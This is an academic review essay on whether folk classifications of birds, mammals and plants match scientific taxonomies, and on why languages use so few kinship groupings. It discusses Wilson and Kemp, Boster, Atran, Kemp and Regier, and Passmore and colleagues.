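Wilson and Kemp began with the graded measure that Hunn devised for near misses. They illustrate the calculation with *yukwurrijija*, an Anindilyakwa category that contains the little eagle, two kites and one species of falcon. The checklist goes up from species in four steps, to genus, family, order and the class of all birds.

1. Find the largest groups on the checklist that contain only *yukwurrijija* birds. On the 1974 list there are two: a group made up of the kites and the eagle, and the falcon by itself. The falcon's whole genus doesn't qualify, because it includes another local falcon with a different name.
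2. Find the smallest group that contains all four birds. In 1974 this was an order.
3. Count the steps up to that order from each group found in the first step, and take the larger number. The kites and eagle are one step below it and the falcon is three steps below, so the score is 3.

In 2023 no single order contains all four birds. The smallest group that does is the class of all birds, four steps above the falcon, so the score rises to 4. A category that exactly matches one group on the list scores 0. (The paper names the black falcon as the member of *yukwurrijija* in one place and the brown falcon in another. They belong to the same genus, so the score is the same either way.)

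| | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk generics | 77 | 86 | 68 |
| Perfect matches, 1974 list | 55 (71%) | 76 (88%) | 51 (75%) |
| Perfect matches, 2023 list | 55 (71%) | 74 (86%) | 52 (76%) |
| Average score, 1974 list | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Average score, 2023 list | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Categories that fit the 1974 list better | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Categories that fit the 2023 list better | 4 | 0 | 2 |

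The matches are impressive, but a category that covers exactly one species is a perfect match by definition, so a language with many small categories will score well. Tlingit has about 1.5 species per category, Zapotec 2.2 and Anindilyakwa 2.5, and their scores run from highest to lowest in the same order. The 88% for Tlingit therefore doesn't show that its speakers see birds more as ornithologists do than speakers of the other two languages.

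This first analysis can't reliably show which list the categories fit better. Of the 231 categories, 216 fit both lists equally well. For Anindilyakwa, the 95% confidence interval for the average score runs from 0.36 to 0.82 on the old list and from 0.38 to 0.84 on the new one.

### Predicting which birds share a name

Hunn's score also can't be applied to an evolutionary tree or to body measurements, so Wilson and Kemp turned to pairs of birds. For each pair they asked whether the two species share a folk generic name, and used logistic regression to predict the answer from the distance between them:

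log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·d

Here p is the probability that the two birds share a name, d is the distance, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. If b is negative, birds that are further apart are less likely to share a name. On a checklist, the distance is the number of steps up before the two birds fall into the same group. On the tree, it depends on how far back their branches meet.

They compared models by the Bayesian information criterion,

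BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of fitted values, n the number of observations, and L the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower is better, and the first term penalises a model for extra predictors. By convention, a difference of more than 10 is strong evidence. It corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1 between two models that seemed equally likely beforehand.

| Predictors | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
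|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,427 | 986 | 2,853 |
| 1974 list | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 2023 list | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| Evolutionary tree | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
| 1974 list and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |
| 1974 list, body measurements and tree | 2,405 | 431 | 1,471 |

The scores can be compared only within a column, because each language has a different set of birds.

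The 1974 list is the best single predictor in all three languages. It beats the 2023 list by 96 points for Anindilyakwa, 43 for Tlingit and 11 for Zapotec. Body measurements alone do worse than either list but better than the evolutionary tree. Adding body measurements to the 1974 list improves the score by 282, 46 and 115 points respectively, so they contain information about names that the list lacks. For example, the little eagle and the whistling kite are both called *yukwurrijija*. The 1974 list alone gives them a 39% chance of sharing a name, and adding body measurements raises it to 66%.

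Adding the tree to a model that uses only the 1974 list doesn't improve the score for any of the languages. If the model also includes body measurements, adding the tree improves the Tlingit and Zapotec scores by about 7 points. (In the paper's text, the best model for Zapotec is the one without the tree, but in its table the model with all three predictors scores better.) But in both of these models, among birds equally far apart on the list and equally alike in build, the more distant relatives are more likely to share a name. This makes little biological sense, and is probably a side effect of using both the list and the tree as predictors when they are so similar, since their distances have a correlation of about 0.85 in both languages.

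The BIC differences probably also exaggerate how strong the evidence is. The 152 Zapotec birds make 11,476 pairs, and the formula treats each pair as a separate observation. But the pairs overlap, so moving one bird on the checklist can change its distance to many others. Large categories also count for much more than small ones. *Birds and Words* (Abbott and Kemp, 2020), an earlier study of the same Zapotec names, includes one generic that covers 14 species of hummingbird. These species make 91 pairs that share a name, while a category with a single species makes none.

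This may be why the two analyses disagree about Zapotec. Taken at face value, a difference of 11 points favours the 1974 list by about 200 to 1, but when each category counts once, two categories fit the 2023 list better and only one fits the 1974 list better. A more convincing test would recalculate the regression many times with whole categories left out, and count how often the 1974 list still fit better.

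### Human eyes or outward form

Wilson and Kemp argue that Linnaeus and later naturalists relied on the same senses as everyone else, so they arrived at groups that other people also recognised. The agreement declined as biologists turned to features that people can't perceive. The human-centred view would explain both the early agreement and its decline.

But the decline is very small. Across the three languages, 182 categories matched the 1974 list perfectly and 181 matched the 2023 list. If most of the agreement came from shared human vision, we would expect it to fall more once biologists had evidence beyond what they could see. This argument isn't decisive, because the 2023 checklist revises the 1974 one and keeps most of its groups. An evolutionary tree is a more independent test, and it predicted names worst.

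The tree and the checklists measure distance on different scales. A checklist distance is a whole number of steps from 1 to 4, whereas tree distance varies continuously. The regression assumes that each extra unit of distance changes the log odds of sharing a name by the same amount, which may suit steps better than branch heights. Wilson and Kemp rescaled all the distances to the same average and spread, but this doesn't change the shape of the relationship. The tree might predict shared names better if they used the logarithm of the distance or ranked the pairs from closest to most distant. The comparison between the two checklists avoids this problem, so it is better evidence, though its differences are smaller.

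The body measurements also have a scale problem. The paper describes taking logarithms of skewed measurements, but it doesn't describe putting all eleven on a common scale. A bird twice as long in every direction weighs about eight times as much, so without that step, mass would count for more than any single length.

The measurements are also a flawed stand-in for human perception, because they omit song, as well as colour, which Wilson and Kemp agree is important in folk classification. Their defence of the substitute resembles Ludwig's account of stable clusters, in which observers who attend to different features still pick out the same groups. This defence is plausible, but it supports the world-centred view more than it supports theirs. If measurements of length and weight can capture much of what people see in a bird, observers who measured something else might capture it too.

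In *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, the anthropologist James Boster describes an earlier attempt to find out whether people attend to the same features. Suppose three people are each asked to pick the odd one out from a gull, a jay and a cardinal, and all pick the gull. One might have noticed its webbed feet, another its long beak, and the third its lack of a crest, which the other two birds have. Their agreement would then reflect correlations among the features of birds, and we would learn little from it about human minds.

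In 1989 Boster and Roy D'Andrade took 16 measurements of size and colour from bird specimens and worked out which ones best explained how different groups had classified the birds. The groups were Aguaruna and Huambisa speakers in Peru, American undergraduates who knew nothing about South American birds, and scientists. All the groups relied on the same features, and all used different features for songbirds than for other birds. So part of the agreement comes from people looking at birds in the same way. But Boster and D'Andrade think that people chose the features that were most informative for the birds they were classifying, and a good learner with different senses might do the same.

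An earlier result in the same series is harder to explain by shared human vision alone. The groups agreed more about other birds than about songbirds, which belong to the largest and most recently diversified order of birds. Much the same observers classified both sets of birds, so the difference must have something to do with the birds. Boster concludes that classifications agree only to the extent that the natural order is clear. It would be useful to check whether Wilson and Kemp's languages show the same pattern.

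The observer's size may matter too. Abbott and Kemp found that larger birds tend to share their Zapotec generic name with fewer other species. People might group small birds together because they find them hard to tell apart, and an observer with sharper sight might divide them more finely. But body mass explained only about 10% of the variation in category size. How often birdwatchers reported a species in Oaxaca explained about 0.5%, although commonly seen species were more likely to have a name at all.

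The main weakness of the human-centred argument is its assumption that structure in the world means ancestry. Wilson and Kemp treat evolutionary relationships as the best scientific account of objective structure, so they attribute differences between folk categories and ancestry to human perception. But a bird's build is as much a fact about the world as its ancestry. Someone who wants to know how a bird flies or what it can catch may learn more from its wings and beak than from its relatives. Hunn combined the two views, attributing the agreement to common ways of forming concepts applied to a shared world.

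In the case of *yukwurrijija*, an observer who compared bodies might group the falcon with the kites, while one who read DNA (as some neural networks do) would separate them, and neither would be mistaken. This counts against the "unique" version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for groups of several species. It is less of a problem for the "menu" version, since build and ancestry may be two of a small number of good ways to group birds.

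These results come from three languages, and two of the three inventories come from Hunn's fieldwork or collaboration. The advantage of the 1974 list ranges from 11 to 96 points across these languages, so a larger sample could give a different result. AVONET covers every living bird species, so the same analysis would work for any language with a good inventory of bird names.

### Two fruit trees in Borneo

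The regression uses scientific species as its units, so it can't detect cases where people divide what biologists treat as one species. Wilson and Kemp mention such a case as evidence against their hypothesis.

The Iban people of Sarawak, in Malaysian Borneo, distinguish *lumok*, a widely cultivated fruit tree, from *pingan*, a more slender tree of the forest. According to Mongabay's *Indigenous knowledge settles question of a Bornean tree species* (2022), the Dusun people of Sabah make the same distinction and call the trees *timadang* and *tonggom-onggom*. Botanists had long classified both as a single species, *Artocarpus odoratissimus*, a relative of breadfruit and jackfruit. The botanist Elliot Gardner also thought they were one species when he began collecting samples, but Iban and Dusun field botanists repeatedly told him there were two.

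Gardner and his colleagues, who included Iban field botanists, then compared DNA from living trees and old herbarium specimens. They reported in *Engagement with indigenous people preserves local knowledge and biodiversity alike* (2022) that the trees are separate species. They called the wild one *Artocarpus mutabilis*, reviving a name that the Italian botanist Odoardo Beccari had proposed more than a century earlier.

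Here genetics brought science closer to a folk classification, the reverse of the trend that Wilson and Kemp report for birds. This case doesn't refute the shared-observer explanation, because the differences between *lumok* and *pingan* are easy to perceive. *Comparative leaf anatomy between two sister species* (Ruslan, Gardner and Ahmad Puad, 2026) describes *lumok* as having larger leaves, thicker twigs and bigger, sweeter fruit, while *pingan* often has long hairs on its twigs and leaves. Beccari presumably saw some of these differences too.

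But shared senses don't explain much here either. The botanists who merged the species had the same senses as the Iban, but probably much less experience of the living trees. Malay speakers call both trees *tarap*, so even people in the same region don't all name the difference. The Iban also had a practical reason to notice it, since they grow one of the trees, which has much better fruit.

Like the Irula grass, this is a single case that DNA confirmed, so we can't infer from it how often local distinctions hold up. It is good evidence of a real division because the division can be found in several independent ways. Ruslan and colleagues examined leaves from five trees of each kind under the microscope. The tiny glandular hairs on the underside had eight cells in *lumok* and six in *pingan*, and one supporting tissue in the midrib was eight to ten layers thick in *lumok* but only three or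 four in *pingan*. An interest in fruit might explain why the Iban noticed two kinds of tree, but it doesn't explain why leaf cells and DNA separate the same two kinds.

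## Itza' Maya and Americans sorting the same kinds of animals

A list of names shows which organisms people group together, but not how they think the groups are related or what they would infer about one group from another. Two communities might both have a word for squirrels but disagree about whether squirrels are more like monkeys or rats, or whether a disease of red squirrels is likely to affect all squirrels. Researchers study the first question by having people sort animals into piles, and the second by asking them to draw inferences. Several of these studies compare Americans with the Itza' Maya, who live in the rainforest of Petén in northern Guatemala.

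### What sorting adds to names

Boster points out how many relationships go unnamed. Suppose people could arrange 512 folk generics in a tree by dividing groups in two again and again. The tree would have 511 groups above the generics, but folk taxonomies typically name at most ten life forms, so about 500 of the groups would have no name. In a successive pile sort, participants split and combine piles of specimens until they have produced the whole tree. Fifteen specimens can form more than 200 trillion different trees, so even a small sort gives researchers a lot of detail to compare. (It also makes people finish the tree where they have no opinion, which adds noise.)

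Names are also an uncertain guide to which single species people distinguish. Arcilla, Salazar Samecash and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Bird's Name?*, recorded 427 bird species with members of ten Aguaruna communities in Peru. They identified unique Aguaruna names for only 161, about 38%, although earlier studies had suggested that most species had one. We can't tell from the names alone whether Aguaruna speakers see no difference among some of the other 266 species or see differences they don't name.

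### Mammals in Petén and Michigan

In a 1997 study, Alejandro López, Atran and others compared how Itza' Maya and college students from rural Michigan sorted and reasoned about their local mammals. Atran (2002), in *Modular and cultural factors in biological understanding*, reports that most basic mammal names in both groups denoted a single scientific species: 36 of 42 Itza' names (86%) and 30 of 40 Michigan names (75%). For 25 of the Itza' names and 21 of the Michigan names, the species was also the only local member of its genus, so the name matched the genus as well as the species.

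However, the groups reasoned differently about the same kinds of animals. López and his colleagues showed participants a similar pair of mammals and a dissimilar pair, told them that each pair shared a different disease, and asked which disease was more likely to affect mammals in general. The American students tended to choose the dissimilar pair's disease, reasoning that a disease that affects two very different mammals probably affects many of those in between. According to *Knowledge & Category-Based Induction*, the Itza' chose the pair for which they could best explain why both animals had the disease, and this was often the more similar pair.

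Knowledge of ecology can make the Itza' answer the more sensible one. Someone might think that two very different animals would catch the same disease only if a third animal had bitten both, and that would be little reason to expect the disease in other mammals. The Itza' differ from the students in both culture and knowledge of living animals, so this comparison can't show which explains their different answers. Either way, people can form much the same categories and still draw different conclusions from them.

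### From one kind of woodpecker to all woodpeckers

In *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (1997), Atran, Estin and colleagues studied a simpler kind of inference, from a narrow category to a broader one that contains it. They tested 12 Itza' aged 50 to 80 and 21 people raised in Michigan aged 17 to 25. They told participants that all members of the narrow category had some property, then asked whether all, some or no members of the broader category had it too. For the Itza', the property was an invented disease, such as a blood disease in animals or a root disease in plants. The Americans also answered questions about unfamiliar proteins and enzymes.

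One series of Itza' categories ran from narrow to broad as follows:

black-backed red woodpecker → red woodpecker → woodpecker → bird → animal

Both groups' confidence stayed about level up to the folk generic, such as "woodpecker", and then dropped sharply. The level of the narrower category made almost no difference. To the Itza', for example, a disease of all woodpeckers was no better evidence about all birds than a disease of one variety of woodpecker. If people simply judged how similar the two categories are, their confidence should have fallen a little with each step up. A model published in 1990 by psychologists led by Daniel Osherson predicts this gradual decline when extended to folk ranks.

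Atran and colleagues also used a regression to measure how much of the variation in the answers depended on the level of the broader category. The table gives the share explained by each possible break between levels, first for whether people answered "all" and then for whether they thought at least some members had the property.

| Break between | Itza', "all" | Itza', at least some | Michigan, "all" | Michigan, at least some |
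|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom and life form | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| Life form and generic | 18.3% | 36.1% | 25.8% | 3.4% |
| Generic and specific | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The groups look alike in the "all" columns, where the break above the generic explains far more than the other breaks. They look much less alike in the other two. When the Americans judged whether at least some members had the property, the larger break came between the life form and the kingdom. If they were told that larks had a certain protein, they might not think that all birds had it, but they were more willing to think that some birds did than that some other animals did.

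Atran and colleagues treat this as a secondary effect, in which Americans fall back on broad groups because they have lost touch with nature. They may be right. In a combined score that uses all three answers, the main break still falls above the generic level in both groups, and it explains 37.2% of the variation for the Itza' and 19.5% for the Americans. But the claim that both groups favour the generic level is much better supported for conclusions about every member of a category than for conclusions about some members.

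Some organisms were also exceptions. The Itza' extended diseases to fish in general more readily than to other life forms, probably because they believe water carries disease best. So the favoured level can depend on the property as well as the organism. The Itza' also drew finer distinctions among trees, which they have long tended, and were less confident about extending a disease from a variety to a folk generic than to a folk specific. The Americans gave some weight to "fish" and "bird" as well as to the generics. When told that one kind of trout, shark or bass had a property, they extended it to all fish in 39% of their answers, compared with 4% to all animals.

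The weak inferences to life forms may help explain why the Itza' class bats with birds. Their life form *ch'iich'* includes both, even though bats are mammals. This grouping would lead to false conclusions if the Itza' routinely assumed that whatever was true of one *ch'iich'* was true of the rest. But they were no more willing to extend a disease from one kind of bird to all *ch'iich'* than to all animals. The category may serve mainly to sort animals by how they move, and bats and birds both fly. A direct test would be to tell Itza' participants about a disease of vultures and ask whether bats or squirrels were more likely to have it, but the experiment only included questions about vultures, hawks and woodpeckers.

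### Atran's argument for an evolved faculty

The Itza' know a lot about individual kinds of plants and animals, so we would expect them to favour the generic level. It is more surprising that the Americans do too. Boster cites work by John Gatewood showing that American college students know "maple", "oak" and "elm" as names of trees, but very often can't identify any of these trees.

Earlier experiments had suggested that Americans favour a different level. In 1976 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues looked for a "basic level", at which people can list many common features for a category and picture its average shape. "Chair" is basic because people list many more features for it than for "furniture", but only a few more for "kitchen chair" than for "chair". Rosch expected the basic level for living things to match Berlin's generic rank, the level of maple and trout. For American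 students it was the level of tree and fish, except for very familiar animals such as dogs and chickens.

The evolved-faculty argument starts from this mismatch. If Americans expected members of a category to share hidden properties because they had noticed many visible similarities, their inferences should also weaken sharply above the level of "tree" and "fish", but they weaken above "maple" and "trout" instead. Atran and colleagues conclude that people must already have an expectation that doesn't come from visible similarities. On their account, people everywhere presume that each folk generic has an essence, a hidden cause that makes its members look, grow and behave as they do. They presume this before they know what the essence is, or much else about the organism. Atran's example is a tadpole and a frog, which people regard as the same animal although the two look and behave differently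 and live in different places.

A child can see one picture of an unfamiliar animal and at once take it to represent a whole kind with shared insides. That conclusion doesn't follow from any finite number of pictures, so the learner must contribute something. Atran thinks this contribution is specific to living things and probably innate, and that natural selection may have favoured it because our ancestors needed to find food and avoid predators and poisons. As further evidence, his 2002 chapter reports that urban American and Yukatek Maya children as young as four or five reason as if each species had an inborn potential. He also argues that only living things come in ranks. A chair is a kind of furniture and a car is a kind of vehicle, but no rank of "artefact species" includes both chairs and cars in the way that the generic rank includes both pigs and lemon trees.

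### Does the result require a special faculty?

The anthropologist Roy D'Andrade reviewed this dispute in 1995 and judged it undecided. He contrasted Atran's view with Rosch's view that people learn natural kinds quickly because the features of each kind occur together so reliably. He did not yet find the evidence for a universal theory of essences compelling. The inference experiments are better evidence than he had, but less specialised explanations could also account for their results.

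The most awkward problem is that all the narrow categories in the Michigan experiment had names built from the generic, such as "bald eagle" and "white-collared bald eagle". Anyone can tell from these names that the animals are kinds of eagle, but not from the word "eagle" that an eagle is a bird. The Itza' names mostly work the same way. *Ch'om* is a vulture and *b'ox ch'om* is a black vulture. So participants may have been confident up to the generic because the longer names made the categories seem like minor variants of a single thing.

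Atran and colleagues accept that names can trigger biological expectations, but argue that language can't supply the expectations themselves. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that names explain everything. But people could learn what longer names usually mean from "kitchen chair" as easily as from "bald eagle", without any faculty for biology. A better test would use narrow categories with their own names, such as the tabby and the winesap apple, which Atran mentions. If people generalized as confidently from tabbies to cats as from bald eagles to eagles, the names would matter less.

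An experiment that includes only living things also can't easily show that a faculty is specific to them. Asking the same questions about tools, metals or minerals would show whether a similar break appears there. Even if it didn't, Americans might have learned the expectation rather than inherited it. They know dogs and chickens well, and for these animals Rosch's basic level was the generic level. Someone who has found that dogs have a lot in common with each other might expect the same of oaks. They would still need to be able to generalise from one kind to another, but they wouldn't need a faculty designed for plants and animals.

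Other critics doubt that folk taxonomies have such tidy ranks. Robert Randall objected in 1976 that people may not have the whole hierarchy in their heads, even if they agree to each link when an anthropologist asks about it. The links are also not always consistent. Boster notes that people class scrub oaks as oaks, and oaks as trees, but count the scrub oak as a shrub. He adds that the naming rules Berlin used to identify ranks give odd results for familiar animals. The rules would make "dog" a life form, like "bird", because "dog" includes "hound" and "terrier", which include the basset hound and the Jack Russell terrier.

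Medin and Waxman describe a wider disagreement between Berlin, who attributes agreement across cultures to patterns in nature, and Atran, who attributes it to the human mind. But the two views partly explain different things. An innate belief that every animal belongs to a kind with its own essence would explain why people expect jaguars to have the same insides. It wouldn't explain how people know which animals are jaguars and which are pumas. They must learn that by looking at the animals or from someone who has. Another kind of mind could therefore recognize the same species that people do without treating the generic level as special for inference.

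### American students and Amazonian birds

Studies from the 1980s tested whether people need a shared culture to find the same groups. In 1986, Boster, Berlin and John O'Neill laid out bird specimens on long tables in Peru and asked speakers of Aguaruna and Huambisa, two Jivaroan languages, to name each one. The speakers often disagreed, and the researchers used the disagreements as data. They scored each pair of specimens from 0, if the two never shared a name, to 1, if people named them identically. The birds that people confused tended to be close relatives in the scientific classification.

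This result didn't show whether people need long experience of the birds, or an elaborate set of names for them, to agree with scientists. So in 1987 Boster gave some of the same specimens to American undergraduates who had no formal training in zoology and didn't know South American birds. The students did successive pile sorts of 15 songbirds and 15 other birds. Boster chose two sets whose scientific trees had the same shape, so that a simpler tree couldn't explain any difference in agreement between them. The students' sorts agreed considerably with the judgments of the Aguaruna, the Huambisa and the scientists, though less closely for songbirds.

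The students hadn't learned these groupings from Peruvian villagers or ornithologists, so cultural transmission can't be the main cause of the agreement. Hawks and woodpeckers also live in the United States, so general knowledge of birds from home may have helped the students, particularly with the specimens that weren't songbirds. But that knowledge doesn't easily explain the whole difference between the two sets, since the 1986 study had already found the same difference among people who lived alongside both.

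Another of Boster's studies suggests that the birds themselves shape people's judgments. Rosch had asked students at Berkeley to rate how typical various birds were. In 1988 Boster found that the ratings correlated more strongly with how many related species a bird had than with how often it appeared near the students or in print. This is probably because a bird with many relatives looks like many other birds, and so seems typical.

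None of this rules out the shared-observer explanation. If human vision exaggerates some differences between birds and misses others, it would bias the students, the Peruvian villagers and the ornithologists in the same direction, however little contact they had with each other.

But people with the same visual system don't always group things the same way. Atran observes that the constellations of ancient China, Greece and the Aztec Empire have little in common, although many cultures name a few tight groups of stars, such as the Pleiades. Books on plants from the same three civilisations, however, all divide plants into trees and herbs. Most stars in a constellation share little except their direction from Earth, whereas a plant's stem, size and way of growing tend to go together. People seem to agree much more when the things they are sorting have correlated features. To learn how much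 the human visual system contributes to that agreement, researchers would need to give Boster's specimens to an observer with different senses, such as one that can see ultraviolet light, as many birds can.

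## Kinship terms across languages

If the convergence gradient exists, words for relatives should vary more between societies than names for oaks and ducks do. Kinship is a good test because anthropologists can describe any relative in small steps, such as "mother's brother", and then see which relatives a language groups under one word. These groupings vary a lot, but languages use only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and a few basic relations, such as parent and child, are enough to describe those they use.

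### Three men and five groupings

Take a father, a father's brother and a mother's brother. A language can divide these three men among its words in five ways.

| Grouping | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Father alone; father's brother with mother's brother | English |
| All three together | Hawaiian |
| Father with father's brother; mother's brother alone | Iroquois |
| All three apart | Sudanese |
| Father with mother's brother; father's brother alone | None found |

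The fifth grouping is missing from the largest collection of kin terms. *Kinbank* (Passmore, Barth and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of 210,903 terms from 1,229 languages. Of these languages, 728 have a complete set of words for parents and parents' siblings, and none of the 728 uses one word for father and mother's brother but a different one for father's brother.

Related languages inherit their kin terms from a common ancestor, so the 728 cases aren't independent. But even if they amounted to only 20 independent cases, and all five groupings were equally likely, the chance that none of the 20 would use the fifth grouping would be only about 1%.

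Similarly, languages use few of the possible ways to group siblings. Classifying siblings by their sex, the speaker's sex and which of the two is older gives eight kinds of sibling, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Passmore and colleagues cite a 1967 study in which just 12 types of grouping covered 98% of the languages observed.

### Murdock's six types

In 1860 Lewis Henry Morgan heard an Iowa man on a reservation in Nebraska call a small boy "uncle". This led Morgan to a lifelong study of the world's kinship systems (Levinson, 2012, *Kinship and Human Thought*). In 1949 the anthropologist George Peter Murdock formalised six types of kinship system, which differ mainly in their words for cousins. Four of them have the same names as the patterns above, except that the English pattern belongs to the Inuit type (called "Eskimo" in older work).

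The types depend on the distinction between parallel and cross cousins, which everyday English kinship terms don't mark. Parallel cousins are the children of a father's brother or a mother's sister, and cross cousins are the children of a father's sister or a mother's brother.

| Type | Words for cousins |
|---|---|
| Inuit | Different from the words for siblings, with no split between parallel and cross cousins |
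| Hawaiian | The same as for siblings |
| Iroquois | Parallel cousins are called siblings, and cross cousins have their own words |
| Sudanese | Each kind of cousin has its own word |
| Crow | Like Iroquois, but a father's sister's son is called "father" |
| Omaha | Like Iroquois, but a mother's brother's son is called by the word for mother's brother |

The boy in Nebraska was probably the kind of cousin shown in the last row. Levinson gives the Tzeltal Maya as another example of the Omaha type. Tzeltal speakers classify vertebrates much as zoologists do, but they differ from English speakers on which relatives count as uncles.

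Murdock's types hide a lot of variation. *No universals in the cultural evolution of kinship terminology* (Passmore and Jordan, 2020) gives the example of Lozi, spoken in Zambia, and Tongan, which both count as Hawaiian. Lozi distinguishes cousins by their sex, but Tongan distinguishes them by whether they are the same sex as the speaker. *Kin Against Kin* (Passmore, Barth and colleagues, 2021) also found, in a sample of 1,107 languages, that many combine features of several types.

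### Kemp and Regier's trade-off

The best-known explanation for why languages use so few groupings is that kin terms must be both easy to learn and useful for telling people apart. A single word for all relatives would be easy to learn but nearly useless, while a separate word for every relative would be precise but hard to remember. Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, tested whether real languages balance these two needs well.

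Kemp and Regier drew two family trees, one with 24 relatives of a woman and one with 32 relatives of a man. A kin system divides these 56 relatives into categories, each with its own word, which allows about 10⁵⁵ possible systems. The data came from Murdock's survey of 566 languages, which had complete terms for 487. They found 410 different systems among these languages, and the most common occurred only six times. Murdock had avoided including closely related languages with similar systems, so a random sample of languages would probably look less varied. The main analysis left out cousins, so it doesn't directly test Murdock's types.

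They measured complexity by the number of rules needed to define all of a system's terms. The definitions start from primitives such as "parent" and "female", and each rule builds a new term from at most two existing ones. "Mother" is a parent who is female, and "grandmother" is the mother of a parent. The shortest description of the English system has 15 rules. Northern Paiute, from the western United States, has 18 terms and needs 24 rules, partly because some relatives call each other by the same term, as a girl and her mother's mother do.

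The other measure is communicative cost, which is how much a listener still needs to be told after hearing the word. If pᵢ is the probability that a speaker needs to refer to relative i, and P is the total probability of all the relatives who share i's word, then

cᵢ = −log₂(pᵢ / P), and the cost of the system is C = Σ pᵢcᵢ.

If someone says "my grandmother" and is equally likely to mean either one, the listener needs one more bit.

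To apply this to the three men, suppose a speaker refers to the father 80% of the time and to each of the uncles 10% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

| Pattern | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Sudanese | 0 |
| English | 0.20 |
| Iroquois | 0.45 |
| The missing fifth grouping | 0.45 |
| Hawaiian | 0.92 |

The missing grouping has exactly the same communicative cost as the Iroquois one, so communicative cost can't explain why only one of them exists, but complexity might. A father and his brothers are the men of one set of siblings, whereas a category that includes the father and the mother's brother but not the father's brother is hard to describe except by listing its members. There may also be a social reason, since in many societies brothers live together or belong to the same descent group, while the mother's brother belongs to another.

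### How close real systems come

Kemp and Regier called one kinship system better than another if it was simpler or more informative and no worse on the other measure. A system is near-optimal if few alternatives are better. They couldn't check all 10⁵⁵ systems, so they made several narrower comparisons.

First they listed about 71,000 categories that could be defined in up to three steps, and sampled systems built from them. Most real systems lay near the frontier, where no system can become simpler without becoming less informative. They then compared the real systems with all 830 million that can be assembled from categories found in more than two real languages, and the real systems again tended to lie near the frontier. This is a harder test because the invented systems consisted entirely of categories that people actually use.

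They also rearranged real systems, for example by swapping the pattern of words for grandparents with the pattern for grandchildren. The original was usually better than the rearranged version and rarely worse. One reason is that people talk more about close and older relatives, so having more words for them is useful.

Kemp and Regier applied the same estimates of how often people mention each relative to every language, though the estimates came only from English and German texts. Some of the pattern should hold anywhere, because everybody has parents and not everybody has children. But people who depend on a mother's brother for land presumably talk about him more than Germans typically talk about theirs.

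Levinson raised a different objection, that existing systems may largely descend from one another. If a few ancient systems happened to be simple and informative, and their descendants changed slowly, the modern ones would cluster together without any continuing pressure to stay that way. This is possible, but the 410 different systems suggest a good deal of change. If that change had been random, we would expect many languages to have drifted away from the frontier, since most possible systems are far from it.

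The result also depends on the list of primitives, which Kemp and Regier took from earlier studies of kinship. Anthropologists had chosen these primitives because they described real kin terms neatly, so it isn't surprising that real kin terms can be described briefly with them. A mind that started from other primitives, such as who shares a house with whom, might find different groupings simple. A stronger test would be to choose the primitives without looking at kin terms, perhaps from the distinctions that people or other primates make in dealing with relatives, and then see whether real systems still did better than other possible ones.

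### A retest with neural networks

Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, estimated how often people mention each relative, separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. They measured complexity by how much information a word carries about the relative instead of by counting rules. They found that all four languages lie exactly on the optimal curve for an ideal listener, who interprets each word with the correct probabilities.

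This sounds like striking support for Kemp and Regier, but it follows from the definitions. Let H be the uncertainty about which relative the speaker means before saying anything, C the complexity, L the information lost, and D a penalty for the listener's mistakes. Le and colleagues prove that

L = H − C + D.

For an ideal listener D is zero, so L and C add up to H however the language groups relatives. In the example of the three men, H is 0.92 bits. The Iroquois grouping and the fifth grouping, which no language in Kinbank uses, both lose 0.45 bits and have a complexity of 0.47. A vocabulary that assigned relatives to words at random would also be optimal by this measure. Le and colleagues accept that even a nearly uninformative system can count as optimal, and much of their paper is about what happens when listeners make errors. But their result can't explain why languages group relatives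 as they do.

They also trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one network names a relative and the other picks out that relative. The networks developed their own words, and stopping their training early kept the vocabulary from becoming too complex. The networks' systems came closer to the curve than simulated human communication in which the listener made errors 1% of the time.

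The researchers gave the networks a family tree with links from parent to child and labels for sex and relative age. The networks had to work out who was whose sibling, but they didn't have to discover parenthood. The two measures reported, accuracy and distance from the curve, also don't show whether the networks grouped relatives the way any human language does. It would be more informative to give networks only records of who lives with, feeds and inherits from whom, and then look inside the networks for anything that corresponds to "parent".

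### Marriage, residence and the history of kin terms

The trade-off allows many good systems, and anthropologists have usually explained which one a society uses by its customs of marriage, residence and descent. In the classic example, people may marry cross cousins but not parallel cousins, so it makes sense to have different words for them, as Iroquois-type systems do.

Many older studies supported such theories by counting societies, which can exaggerate the evidence because related societies may have inherited both the custom and the words. Passmore and Jordan avoided this by using family trees of languages to estimate whether customs and kin terms had changed together. They tested 18 theories with data from 176 societies in three language families: Austronesian, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan. Only 19 of 57 tests supported the theories, and no theory was supported in all three families.

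The link between Iroquois-type terms and a preference for cross-cousin marriage varies widely across language families. The two seem to have evolved together in Austronesian and Bantu, where the log Bayes factors, which measure support for linked change, are 9.79 and 13.85. In the Uto-Aztecan sample, no society with Iroquois-type terms practised cross-cousin marriage.

Even the Bantu result depends on how researchers define the terms. Passmore and colleagues used Kinbank's more detailed data to test whether the Iroquois grouping of words for parents and their siblings had evolved together with permission to marry cross cousins in 56 Bantu societies. This grouping uses one word for father and father's brother but not mother's brother, and one word for mother and mother's sister but not father's sister. They found no evidence for a link, and for the words for men the data favoured separate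 evolution (−2.28). One study looked at preferred marriage and words for cousins, and the other at permitted marriage and words for parents and their siblings, so the results don't flatly contradict each other. But a strong causal connection should probably have shown up in both. An earlier study by Guillon and Mace (2016), *A Phylogenetic Comparative Study of Bantu Kinship Terminology*, also found only limited support for links between Bantu kin terms and social organisation.

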